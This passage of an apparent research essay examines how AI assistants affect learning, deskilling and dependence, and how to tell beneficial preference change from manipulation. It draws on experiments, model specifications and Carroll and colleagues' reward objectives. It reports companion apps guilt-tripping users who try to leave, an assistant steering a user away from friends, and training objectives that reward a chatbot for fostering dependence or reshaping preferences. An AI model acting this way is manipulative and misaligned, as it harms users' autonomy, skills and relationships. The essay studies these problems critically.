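Waiting for users to complain would take longer still. Students and parents may not connect a gradual fall in scores with AI. A teacher usually sees marks in only one subject, where a 20% drop over six months is much more common than in a student's overall average. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% by June 2024, because most students had not yet started using it. A year later the figure was 9.9%.

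### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

In multiple studies, people who ask an assistant for answers do worse afterwards than people who ask it to explain. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems when working without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the assistant.

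Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their programmers and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How programmers used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
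| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

Similarly, the undergraduates who worked with AI to understand the topic kept their test gains a week later, whereas those who had it write for them produced better essays only while they had access to it. In China, 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework faster than the fastest non-users, and the learning losses were concentrated among these faster students. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users got similar exam scores to them.

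Users in these studies chose how to use the assistant. The researchers randomized only who had access to it or, in China, observed who used it. People who asked for explanations may have been more curious, more able or less rushed, and if so they would have done better anyway. The studies therefore don't establish that a chatbot which explains things will protect people's skills.

Suppose 100 people get an assistant that has no effect on learning. Fifty of them are keen and will score 80 on the test, and the other fifty will score 60. If 40 of the keen people and 10 of the others ask for explanations, and the rest ask for answers, those who ask for explanations will average 76 and those who ask for answers will average 64. The first average is 12 points higher even though asking for explanations taught nobody anything.

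In the fraction experiment, the 12% of people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% of those who never had one. Both groups had worked without AI, so the assistant can hardly explain the difference. More likely, the people who chose not to use it were better at fractions or more determined to begin with.

Such differences between people may not explain the whole pattern. The groups in the fraction experiment did about equally well on a test beforehand, although it had only three easy problems and was therefore a crude check. In China, students who kept spending a normal amount of time on homework had not been better students before they used AI. But they may have had stricter parents, or known more about how to study with AI, and either could have helped them in other ways.

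Fan sorts the evidence by what the researchers randomised. Three of the experiments she reviews randomly assigned the kind of help the system offered. In one, Turkish classes got either GPT Base or GPT Tutor. Others randomly assigned only whether people had access. None randomly assigned how people used the help they got, so Fan considers the idea that learning depends on who does the thinking a strong hypothesis that has not yet been established.

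Other experiments support parts of the idea. In one that Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, which shows that an AI can teach well when the learner does the work. Wu and colleagues made help cheaper for a random group and found only weak evidence that this slowed learning. They found a stronger link between working longer before asking for help and improving more, but participants had chosen how long to work.

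The kind of help matters more to a developer than how people choose to use it, because a developer can change what the chatbot does but not who its users are. The obvious experiment would randomly assign users to one of two equally accurate chatbots, one that gives answers first and one that explains first, then test everyone without help after a few weeks. Even if the explaining chatbot led to higher scores, users might not engage with it. Khanmigo was set up to coach, but most students sent it little more than bare answers.

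### Losing a skill that people already had

The studies discussed so far concern people who were learning something, but experts may also lose a skill when an assistant takes over part of their work. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

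The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested whether doctors' unaided performance declines after they use AI tools. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The data covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the fall, it did so within three months, in doctors who had already mastered the skill.

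The study compares detection before and after centres introduced AI, but it has no comparison group to show how detection would have changed without AI. The patients examined without AI in the later months may have been younger or healthier, or their cases may have differed because the centres now used AI for the others. The season or a longer trend could also have affected detection.

If detection at similar centres without AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, the fall linked to AI would be 2 points instead of 6. If it had risen to 30%, the fall linked to AI would be 8 points. The uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points covers only chance variation, not such changes.

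Learning with AI from the beginning may have a different effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better on their own than doctors who trained conventionally. The comparison used past records of only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the difference.

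## Telling healthy reliance from cultivated dependence

A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI has lost some skill, but may still be right to rely on it. If the AI runs during every examination and catches adenomas the doctor would have missed, patients are better off. Most reliance is more ordinary, such as relying on doctors to read scans, maps to find an address or calculators to split a bill, and few people wish they didn't do it. Penalising all reliance would train a chatbot to be useless, so developers have to penalise reliance that grows because it increases the chatbot's reward rather than because it helps the user.

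### Reliance, trust, lost skill and dependence

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. They define trust as the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose. Trust is warranted when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it, and those who trust it too little don't use it even when it is good.

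Trust should also vary with the task. Suppose a chatbot is right about formulas 99% of the time and about tax deadlines 80% of the time. A shop owner who accepts its formulas but looks up the deadlines has matched her trust to its accuracy on each task. If she trusts it equally on both, she will eventually file late.

Loss of skill is a fall in what someone can do unaided, and it often accompanies sensible reliance. Few people regret being slow at long division. Cultivated dependence is defined by what caused the reliance. Two people might ask a chatbot for the same spreadsheet formula every Monday. One finds spreadsheets boring and would rather spend her time on other things. The chatbot once falsely told the other that she would never manage them. Both have good reason to trust the formulas, neither can write one, and their later conversations look identical. To tell them apart, a developer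 has to know what each would want if she knew the facts, how her reliance began and what would happen if it stopped.

### Would the user endorse it, knowing the facts?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its chatbot should behave, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it.

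A programmer who never wants to learn the syntax of a language he uses twice a year passes this test easily. He knows that he couldn't write the code himself and that he would learn more by trying, but he would rather spend his time on something else.

Suppose a language learner wants to talk to her Spanish mother-in-law and has the chatbot translate every message between them. She asked for each translation, but after a year she still can't hold a conversation. Askell and colleagues treat cases differently once a person has said that they want to improve. The chatbot therefore needs to know her aim, though even then she may reasonably want a lesson on some days and just a translation on others.

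The test is weakest for a contented user whom the system has kept ignorant. The owner who believes spreadsheets are beyond her will say she is happy to rely on the chatbot, but she might answer differently if she knew two half-hour lessons would be enough. She needs to know about her own abilities and alternatives, and a chatbot that benefits from her reliance has an incentive to hide these facts. A developer could check by telling a random sample of users what they could learn and how long it would take. If many then changed how they used the chatbot, their earlier contentment was poor evidence that their reliance was healthy.

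### What happens when access ends?

Doing worse than people who never had the help is a better sign of harm than having trouble once the help is taken away. A short-sighted person may be unable to drive without spectacles, but they see about as well as if they had never worn any. The Turkish pupils who lost GPT Base, however, did worse than pupils who had only ever had their books.

Even the better comparison would count against the programmer, because he would know the syntax by now if he had always worked alone. It detects skill that someone lost or never gained, but whether the missing skill matters depends on what the person wants.

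Withdrawal is harder to interpret when people rely on a chatbot for company. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal but notes that it may not be clinically diagnosable. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026) collects similar cases, including a study of 25 Replika users in which updates and faults destroyed trust and caused grief. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users also grieve when a companion's personality changes.

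Users' distress at losing a companion chatbot shows that it mattered to them, but not whether it was good for them, since people grieve for friends too. How they fare in the following weeks is more informative. If a user starts calling an old friend, the chatbot may have been crowding out that friendship, but if they become more isolated, they may have lost real support. The ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but most of them had used it for work rather than company.

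### Did the system create or prolong the need?

This test comes closest to the definition of cultivated dependence. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an audit of five large companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users signalled that they were about to leave, for instance by making them feel guilty or suggesting that they weren't free to go. A user who stays out of guilt is meeting a need that the app has just created.

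Creating a need isn't always bad, however. If a chatbot gets the shop owner interested in Spanish, she now needs practice partners and a dictionary, but she may be delighted. A system can also prolong a need it didn't create. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand. In the reply that OpenAI rules out, the assistant agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me". The assistant didn't cause the falling-out, but its reply makes a reconciliation less likely.

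The test for cultivated dependence should be whether the user's need for help would have shrunk sooner if the chatbot had behaved differently. One person's conversations aren't enough to tell, but a developer can randomly assign users to two versions of the chatbot and compare how many in each group still ask for the same formula six months later.

A chatbot can also prolong a user's need for help through incompetence, such as by giving an explanation too muddled to learn from. This becomes cultivated dependence if training then favours muddled explanations because they bring users back.

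### Does leaving get costlier without added benefit?

The owner's saved history makes leaving the chatbot harder each year, but that can be a fair trade, because a chatbot that knows her accounts also gives better answers. Suppose that moving two years of history by hand would take her ten hours, and that an export button would cut this to ten minutes. By adding the button, the company could spare her nine hours and fifty minutes of work that brings her no benefit, without making the chatbot any worse.

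A user who wants a chatbot more and more while liking it less shows the same pattern in feelings, but some good relationships show it too. For example, an old friendship becomes more painful to lose each year, even in years when it brings no more pleasure than before.

Cultivated dependence can also pass this test. If one discouraging remark on the first day convinced the owner that she needed help, leaving has been equally hard ever since.

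| Case | Endorses it, knowing the facts | Manages alone as well as someone who never had it | System created or prolonged the need | Leaving gets costlier for no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Programmer who doesn't want the syntax | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learner who has everything translated | No | No | Yes, at her request | No |
| Owner told that spreadsheets are beyond her | No, though she says she does | No | Yes, by misleading her | No |

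The learner and the misled owner get almost the same answers, so adding up the answers would not distinguish them. They differ because the owner's reliance is based on something false the chatbot told her. The learner mostly needs a chatbot that asks what her aim is.

### The lonely user

A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening is the hardest case to judge. How often he uses it is weak evidence of whether his reliance is healthy. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how someone copes with distress. He would probably endorse his reliance and grieve if it ended, and he was lonely before he began.

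Correlations do not settle his case either. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that chatbot use and loneliness are linked in both directions. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, and heavy use may make people lonelier.

The most useful thing to know is whether he is keeping up his other relationships. If he has stopped ringing his brother on Sundays, leaving the chatbot gets harder every month because he has less to go back to. If he still rings, his evenings with the chatbot may simply be pleasant.

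The widower may not have a brother. A commenter on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* objects to an instruction that Claude should not let users become attached to it, arguing that the rule is hardest on people with no other relationships. Askell and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which Claude gives emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. That seems right for the widower whether or not he has a brother, provided the chatbot doesn't refer him elsewhere in every conversation.

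### How strong is the evidence for addiction?

Some researchers doubt that chatbot addiction is a distinct disorder. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies establish neither true attachment nor a behavioural addiction.

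The team defines attachment and problematic use strictly. In psychology, being attached to someone means wanting to stay close to them, turning to them in distress, exploring the world more confidently because of them, and suffering when separated. Grief over an altered companion is evidence only of suffering when separated. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm. Using a chatbot for reassurance doesn't meet that definition by itself. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness, but 90% also felt moderate to high support from the chatbot.

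The review has limits. It interprets studies without pooling their results, and its list of studies is not exhaustive. The records of the original search had not survived, so the team had to verify each source afterward. The review covers work up to 2025, so it omits the 2026 experiment in which people gave up AI.

The evidence for chatbot addiction is also limited. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or feared that they were. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse, and found three patterns: role play, emotional attachment, and endless loops of questions and answers. Since everyone in the sample was already worried, the posts show that some people experience their use as addiction, but not how many. *Chatbot relational dependence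 and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes an addiction framework for heavy chatbot use, but it is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations.

Many questionnaires about AI dependence adapt scales for smartphone or social media addiction, and the scoping review of mental health harms warns that some may mix up emotional and practical dependence. If asked whether they would struggle without AI, the programmer and the widower would both say yes, for different reasons. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) describes research on a feeling of "incompleteness" when people can't reach an AI system, which could reflect an emotional bond or an unfinished piece of work.

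The sceptics are right that heavy use and affection do not amount to a disorder, but a chatbot can cultivate dependence in users who don't have one. The misled shop owner has no cravings, uses the chatbot for ten minutes a week and could stop whenever she liked, so a developer who screened only for addiction would miss her.

### When reliance pays despite lost skill

A simple calculation shows how much skill someone can lose and still come out ahead. Suppose that a person succeeds at a task 95% of the time with an assistant. After long reliance, they succeed only 40% of the time without it, while someone who never used it succeeds 70% of the time. If the assistant is available for a share *a* of the tasks, the reliant person's overall success rate is

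$$0.95a+0.40(1-a)=0.40+0.55a$$

At 98% availability, reliance gives 0.939, far above the 0.70 from never using the assistant. Reliance is better whenever 0.40 + 0.55*a* exceeds 0.70, where *a* is availability, so it is better above about 55% availability. Any chatbot that people would pay for is available more often than that.

Never using the assistant isn't the only alternative, though. A third person might use it just as often but keep their skill:

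| | Success with the assistant | Success without it | Overall, at 98% availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses it | – | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Uses it and loses skill | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.939 |
| Uses it and keeps skill | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.945 |

Keeping the skill adds only six successes per thousand tasks, so a developer who rewarded a chatbot for overall success would give it almost no incentive to preserve anyone's skill.

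The average counts every failure as equally bad, but an assistant may be unavailable when failure does the most harm, as when a storm cuts the connection. In 100 tasks, the person who lost skill fails an average of 1.2 times during the two tasks without help, and the person who never used the assistant fails 0.6 times. On the other 98 tasks, the assistant prevents an average of 24.5 failures. Reliance becomes the worse choice only if a failure without the assistant is more than about 41 times as bad as an ordinary one (24.5 divided by 0.6). That is unlikely for spreadsheets but easy to imagine for a pilot whose automation fails in bad weather.

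A larger omission is the skill needed to check the assistant. Suppose the assistant alone is right 90% of the time, and people reach 95% only by catching half of its mistakes. Someone who has lost the skill may catch none. Their overall rate would then fall to 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.890, and the advantage of keeping the skill would grow from 0.6 percentage points to 5.5. They also can't easily tell whether their trust is still warranted after the company changes the model.

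A company can also charge more for an assistant when its users lose skill. If each success is worth $10, the assistant is worth up to $2.50 a task to someone who would succeed 70% of the time without it, and up to $5.50 to someone who would succeed 40% of the time. A user who dropped from the first level to the second would pay more than twice as much for the same assistant. Rewarding a chatbot for revenue could therefore reward it when users lose skill.

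The calculation also leaves out the value of the skill itself. The language learner already gets 95% of her messages across, but she wants to speak Spanish with her mother-in-law, and the success rate of translated messages doesn't measure that.

### Published standards as training signals

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continuing. They normally prepare the client first and suggest other providers where appropriate. The duty applies even if the client enjoys the sessions and would keep paying for them.

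The rule suits help with a definite end, such as a course of support for depression or lessons in basic Spanish, but not help for the programmer, who needs code again with each new job. Turning the rule into a reward also takes care. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users have recovered. If the developer gives one point for every user who finishes, the chatbot earns most by dismissing all 100. The developer could instead check three months later, adding a point for each former user who is well and subtracting one for each who is not. Dismissing everyone would then earn 20 points, while dismissing only the recovered would earn 60. This method requires waiting months for the reward and measuring health independently. It could also teach a chatbot to prefer users who would have recovered anyway, unless the developer compares them with similar people who had no chatbot.

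OpenAI's rules concern the assistant's conduct. The "Respect real-world ties" section of the October 2025 Model Spec bars any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. The assistant may not start flirting or escalate emotional closeness, and it should help users make their own decisions. Neither developers nor users can override the section. An August 2026 update clarified the principles on relationships with teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

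Part of this would work well as a short-horizon reward, because a judge model can read a reply and recognise flirtation or a suggestion that the user's friends don't matter. OpenAI has also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models (*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*). But if a relationship with a chatbot reduces someone's desire for human company, the effect shows up in that person's life, perhaps months later, and a judge that reads conversations can't see evidence such as the widower's Sunday calls.

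OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment addresses the right danger, but OpenAI would need an independent measure of which time is beneficial, especially now that revenue is its main business metric.

Anthropic's standard, reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, fits the widest range of cases because it allows for the programmer and the language learner wanting different things. Anthropic already uses the constitution containing this standard in training, and *Claude's new constitution* says that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. A judge model could score each reply by predicting what the user would endorse, but these predictions would be guesses because few people say whether they want to learn.

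A developer could check those guesses after three months by telling a sample of users what they can do unaided and how long it would take to improve, then asking whether they would choose to rely on the chatbot in the same way again. The answers would be better suited to evaluating the chatbot than to rewarding it, because a programmer who never cared about syntax would give the same answer as one whom the chatbot had talked out of caring.

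## Telling beneficial preference change from manipulation

If one programmer never cared about syntax and a chatbot talked another out of caring, both now want the same thing. Asking them what they want cannot show whether the chatbot harmed the second, so someone has to judge the change itself. A rule against chatbots changing what people want would also forbid much good teaching and therapy. Good maths teaching may lead a pupil to enjoy the subject, and a client who stops believing that his colleagues despise him may start wanting to have lunch with them. Carroll and colleagues point out that in education and therapy, influencing people may be the main reason to build the system.

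Most formal proposals evaluate a preference change by the preferences of one version of the person, such as the person before or after the change. Several philosophers instead ask how the change came about.

### The person before the change

If we judge every later outcome by the user's original preferences, a system gains nothing by making her easier to please. People sometimes ask for this protection. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant follows her earlier preferences, it refuses the order.

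But people also change for good reasons. Another of their characters, Charlie, uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he had at the start, when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the chatbot on Charlie's latest preferences might not fix this, because by then they may just be the preferences the chatbot has kept in place.

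A system that relies on early preferences may still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man they call Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it.

A system that maximises Derek's initial preferences changes what he wants in order to satisfy them. It turns him into a poet and encourages him to remain one for as long as it runs. With his new preferences, Derek scores every step of this life at −10, which comes to −1,000 after a hundred steps.

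Some people will think the system is right at first, because Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy, and plenty of people give up comfort for work they believe in. That defence is much weaker after twenty years, when he has long stopped believing in poetry.

### The person after the change

Later preferences can be better informed. A pupil who has come to enjoy maths knows something about it that she didn't when she hated it. Hindsight feedback relies on the same advantage. But a system judged by later preferences can also change those preferences so that people approve of it, as with the converted Bob. Suppose Alice's assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She then eats fast food without guilt and sincerely approves of the assistant.

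Governments face a similar problem when they "nudge" people, which means steering their choices without forbidding any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses nudges that lead people into experiences that change their values. People may approve of such a nudge afterwards only because it changed them. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that the test may give no single answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy whichever option they chose. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, report that several critics consider changeable preferences a serious obstacle to nudging.

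Being glad of a change can also be a poor sign that it was worth making. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a cafeteria that serves two menus, each with a pill that alters the diner's tastes. Pill A comes with lemon sorbet and pill B with dark chocolate ice cream. The scores here are invented to fit his description:

| | Enjoyment of lemon sorbet | Enjoyment of chocolate ice cream |
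|---|---|---|
| After pill A | 8 | 9 |
| After pill B | −9 | −8 |

Suppose pill A comes with sorbet and pill B comes with ice cream. A diner who takes pill A loves the sorbet but wishes for the ice cream. One who takes pill B hates the ice cream but is glad not to have the sorbet. Pill A is still obviously the better choice, because the diner gets a dessert they love instead of one they hate.

The same thing could happen with a companion chatbot. Suppose a woman used to rate an evening with her friends at 7 and an evening with the chatbot at 4. A year later, she rates an evening with her friends at 1 and one with the chatbot at 3. She now prefers the chatbot and is glad to have it, but the evenings she chooses have fallen in value from 7 to 3. A developer who asked only which she preferred would count this as a success.

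That conclusion assumes that her 7 a year ago and her 3 today are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example of how a system that relies on this assumption can go wrong. One version of a person scores each step at 5 if the system leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her. The influenced version scores the same two actions at 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. But if the system adds up the scores as they come in, ten steps of leaving her alone earn 50, while influencing her until the last step earns 185, because the influenced version gives higher scores to everything.

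Pettigrew accepts comparisons between a person's past, present and future selves, and proposes that we decide by a weighted average of what they value. Selves whose values are far from our present ones get less weight. A system that followed this rule would gain less from turning someone into an extremist, because his new values would count for less the further they moved from his present ones.

But the preferences of a pupil who comes to love maths have also changed a lot. Suppose she now rates a year of lessons at −2 and would later rate it at 6. With equal weights the average is 2, so the tutor should go ahead. With a weight of 0.8 on her current self and 0.2 on her later self, the average is −0.4, so the tutor should not. Her later self may deserve less weight because she is so different, or more because she knows what maths is like. Pettigrew wrote the theory for people making their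 own decisions, and a developer who used it would be choosing the weights for someone else.

### The person who would have existed without the system

Another option is to judge a preference change by the preferences the user would have developed if the system had done nothing. This still lets her change her mind for her own reasons, and the system can't gain by changing her preferences so that she approves of it.

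This rule excludes improvement that only the system could bring about. If a pupil would never have enjoyed maths without the tutor, the judge is a pupil who dislikes maths, and she might prefer a tutor that did her homework. The rule also doesn't protect Derek. He would have stayed ambitious if left to himself, so his ambitious self is still the judge and favours turning him into a poet.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. A social media feed has to show something, and a pupil without this tutor might use another chatbot or ask a relative. A developer can estimate the average result of not having the system by withholding it from a randomly chosen group, but that doesn't show what any particular user would have come to want.

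### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including all of those above:

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at that step | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Lets the system shape the person who judges everything it did |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Locks in early preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
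| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the system | Rules out improvement that needs the system |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at that step, provided that the system leaves their preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The user now, ignoring all later steps | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
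| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the user could become | Often permits only inaction |

Ordinary chatbot training resembles two of these, depending on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, training is close to final reward, because raters compare finished replies and so judge each word after reading the whole reply. If each reply is a step, training is closer to myopic reward.

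Basing privileged reward on the user at her best, calm and fully informed, looks attractive but would require developers to guess what she wants, because that version of her doesn't exist and can't be asked. Their guess might reflect their own values more than hers.

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies under each objective in five small examples, including Bob's conspiracy theories and Derek's poetry. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never led to a policy they judged undesirable, mostly because the policies under both left the person alone. They expect some readers to disagree with these judgments.

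### When every version has to agree

ParetoUD is the most ambitious of the eight, because it tries to allow good influence without anyone having to decide which version of the user is right. It starts from a condition called unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets this condition if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

As before, θ is one version of the user and Θ contains every version the user could become. *EU*_θ(π) is the total score version θ would expect to give everything that happens under π. The policy π_noop does nothing. In words, every version of the user must like the result of π at least as much as having no system.

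Doing nothing always passes, so a second condition narrows the choice. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that it could not improve for any version without making it worse for another. Economists call this Pareto efficiency, which gives the objective its name. Each version compares only its own scores, so the versions don't need to score on the same scale.

Pettigrew proposed a similar check for nudges, that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues say their condition generalises his to systems that act over many steps.

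In practice the condition is very strict. Suppose that a pupil could have either of two sets of preferences, and that a tutor could either do her homework or get her to enjoy maths. These invented scores cover a year:

| Version of the pupil | No tutor | Tutor does her homework | Tutor gets her to enjoy maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes maths | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Enjoys maths | 0 | −1 | 10 |

The pupil who dislikes maths vetoes the lessons, and the gain of 10 cannot make up for her loss of 2. The pupil who enjoys maths vetoes the homework service because she thinks she should do the work herself. She has this veto even if the tutor only ever does homework and she never exists, because the tutor could have created her. Since both services are vetoed, the only remaining option is to have no tutor.

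If the pupil dislikes maths but wants to pass the exam, her present rating of the lessons might be 1 instead of −2. Both versions of her then accept the lessons, and ParetoUD selects them. The rule therefore allows teaching that changes what a pupil wants, as long as she already has some reason to accept it.

Oddly, the vetoes also restrict a chatbot more as it becomes more able to change people, because each version of a person that it could bring about has to agree before it may help. Suppose Bob asks whether a news story is true. If the chatbot could turn him into a conspiracy theorist, that possible Bob gets a veto, and he may object to the fact-checking. A chatbot that couldn't convert him would not face this objection and could answer.

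The condition works best when all the possible versions of a person agree that inaction is bad. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career was chosen, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The condition therefore allows an AI system to encourage either career, but doesn't determine which. When the condition permits nothing useful, Carroll and colleagues think developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

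### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

All eight objectives work from a description of the possible states, the system's actions and the scores. Bob's case suggested that this description may not be enough to tell good influence from bad, and Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a second example.

In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will object.

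Diana's case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Both people dislike the influence at first and want more of it once it has worked. Many people would still say that the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. A rule based only on the structure and the scores can't give both answers, because its input is the same in both cases. Even nudging Diana is open to dispute, since she may need the rest and have every right to be left in peace.

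One could reply that the description leaves out too much. If it recorded that one system spreads falsehoods and the other gets someone to exercise, a rule could treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but they doubt that developers could record everything relevant for a system that talks to people about politics, hobbies and travel. They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent what people want to want. For example, Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, while Bob never wished to believe in conspiracies.

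### How the change came about

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. AI systems should therefore not cause illegitimate changes, and should not prevent legitimate ones as Charlie's chatbot did. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change happens, not on which values it produces. It depends mostly on how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. This suggests several tests, though each has exceptions.

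A change in preference is easier to trust if it came through reasons the person could inspect. Someone who drops a belief because of evidence can re-examine that evidence, while someone worn down by repetition has nothing to check. Adaptive preferences, as the philosopher Jon Elster called them, fail this test. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. He has learned nothing about the grapes, but has stopped wanting them, without noticing, because he can't have them.

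A user who drifts away from her friends and then decides that she never liked them much may be like the fox in Aesop's fable, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. One way to find out is to make the lost option available again. If an old friend suggests dinner and she is delighted, she probably preferred the chatbot only because it was available.

However, a strict demand for reasons would rule out many good changes in preference. Few people could list the reasons they came to love a piece of music. A chatbot can also mislead someone with true reasons, for instance by reminding her of every time her friends cancelled and none of the times they came.

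A second consideration is whether the change would have happened if the person had known what the system was doing and why. If not, that counts heavily against it. But people can know this and still end up believing something false, just as a salesman who admits that he works on commission can still sell someone a bad pension. In the eight-week experiment on political views, open persuasion worked better than covert argument.

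Being able to stop or turn back, which Ammann emphasizes, is a good safeguard while a change is under way but less useful afterwards. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he is free to change back, but he doesn't want to. Some good changes, such as learning to read, can't be undone at will. And Alice asked for a rule she couldn't later cancel, because she expected to be tempted.

It also matters whether the person sought the change. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. An addict, for example, may crave a drug and wish he didn't. Giang, a man in Pettigrew's book, values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He could change this by spending more time with his friend Gail and gradually picking up her tastes. A chatbot that helped him lighten up would be changing his preferences in a direction he had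 chosen.

A system that can change what people want can presumably also change what they want to want. Developers should therefore give more weight to wishes people expressed before the system had much chance to influence them.

Even a sincere wish for change may be poorly informed. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are transformative, meaning that people can't know beforehand what the experience will be like or how it will change what matters to them. If a change were acceptable only when someone fully understood it in advance, nobody could properly choose to have a child.

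In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) asks how a person can give herself new values. If they are continuous with her old ones, it is hard to see how she has really changed, and if they are not, it is hard to see how she brought the change about herself. Callard's answer is aspiration, in which someone works towards a value that she grasps only partly. A pupil might join a maths club because she suspects that there is something in maths that she can't yet see. According to *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard opposes philosophers who treat such a change as a single decision whose effects then unfold on their own.

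This suggests that a tutor or chatbot can reasonably help someone pursue a value she only half understands, provided that she keeps doing the work and can keep deciding whether to continue. But a cult recruiter also tells newcomers that they will understand later. Her agreement at the start isn't enough to tell a good tutor from a recruiter, so a chatbot would have to keep checking whether she still wants to go on.

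### Three changes compared

In the following invented cases, all three people are happy with how they have changed.

- A student's parents make her use a maths tutor. After a few months she enjoys the subject and solves puzzles for fun.
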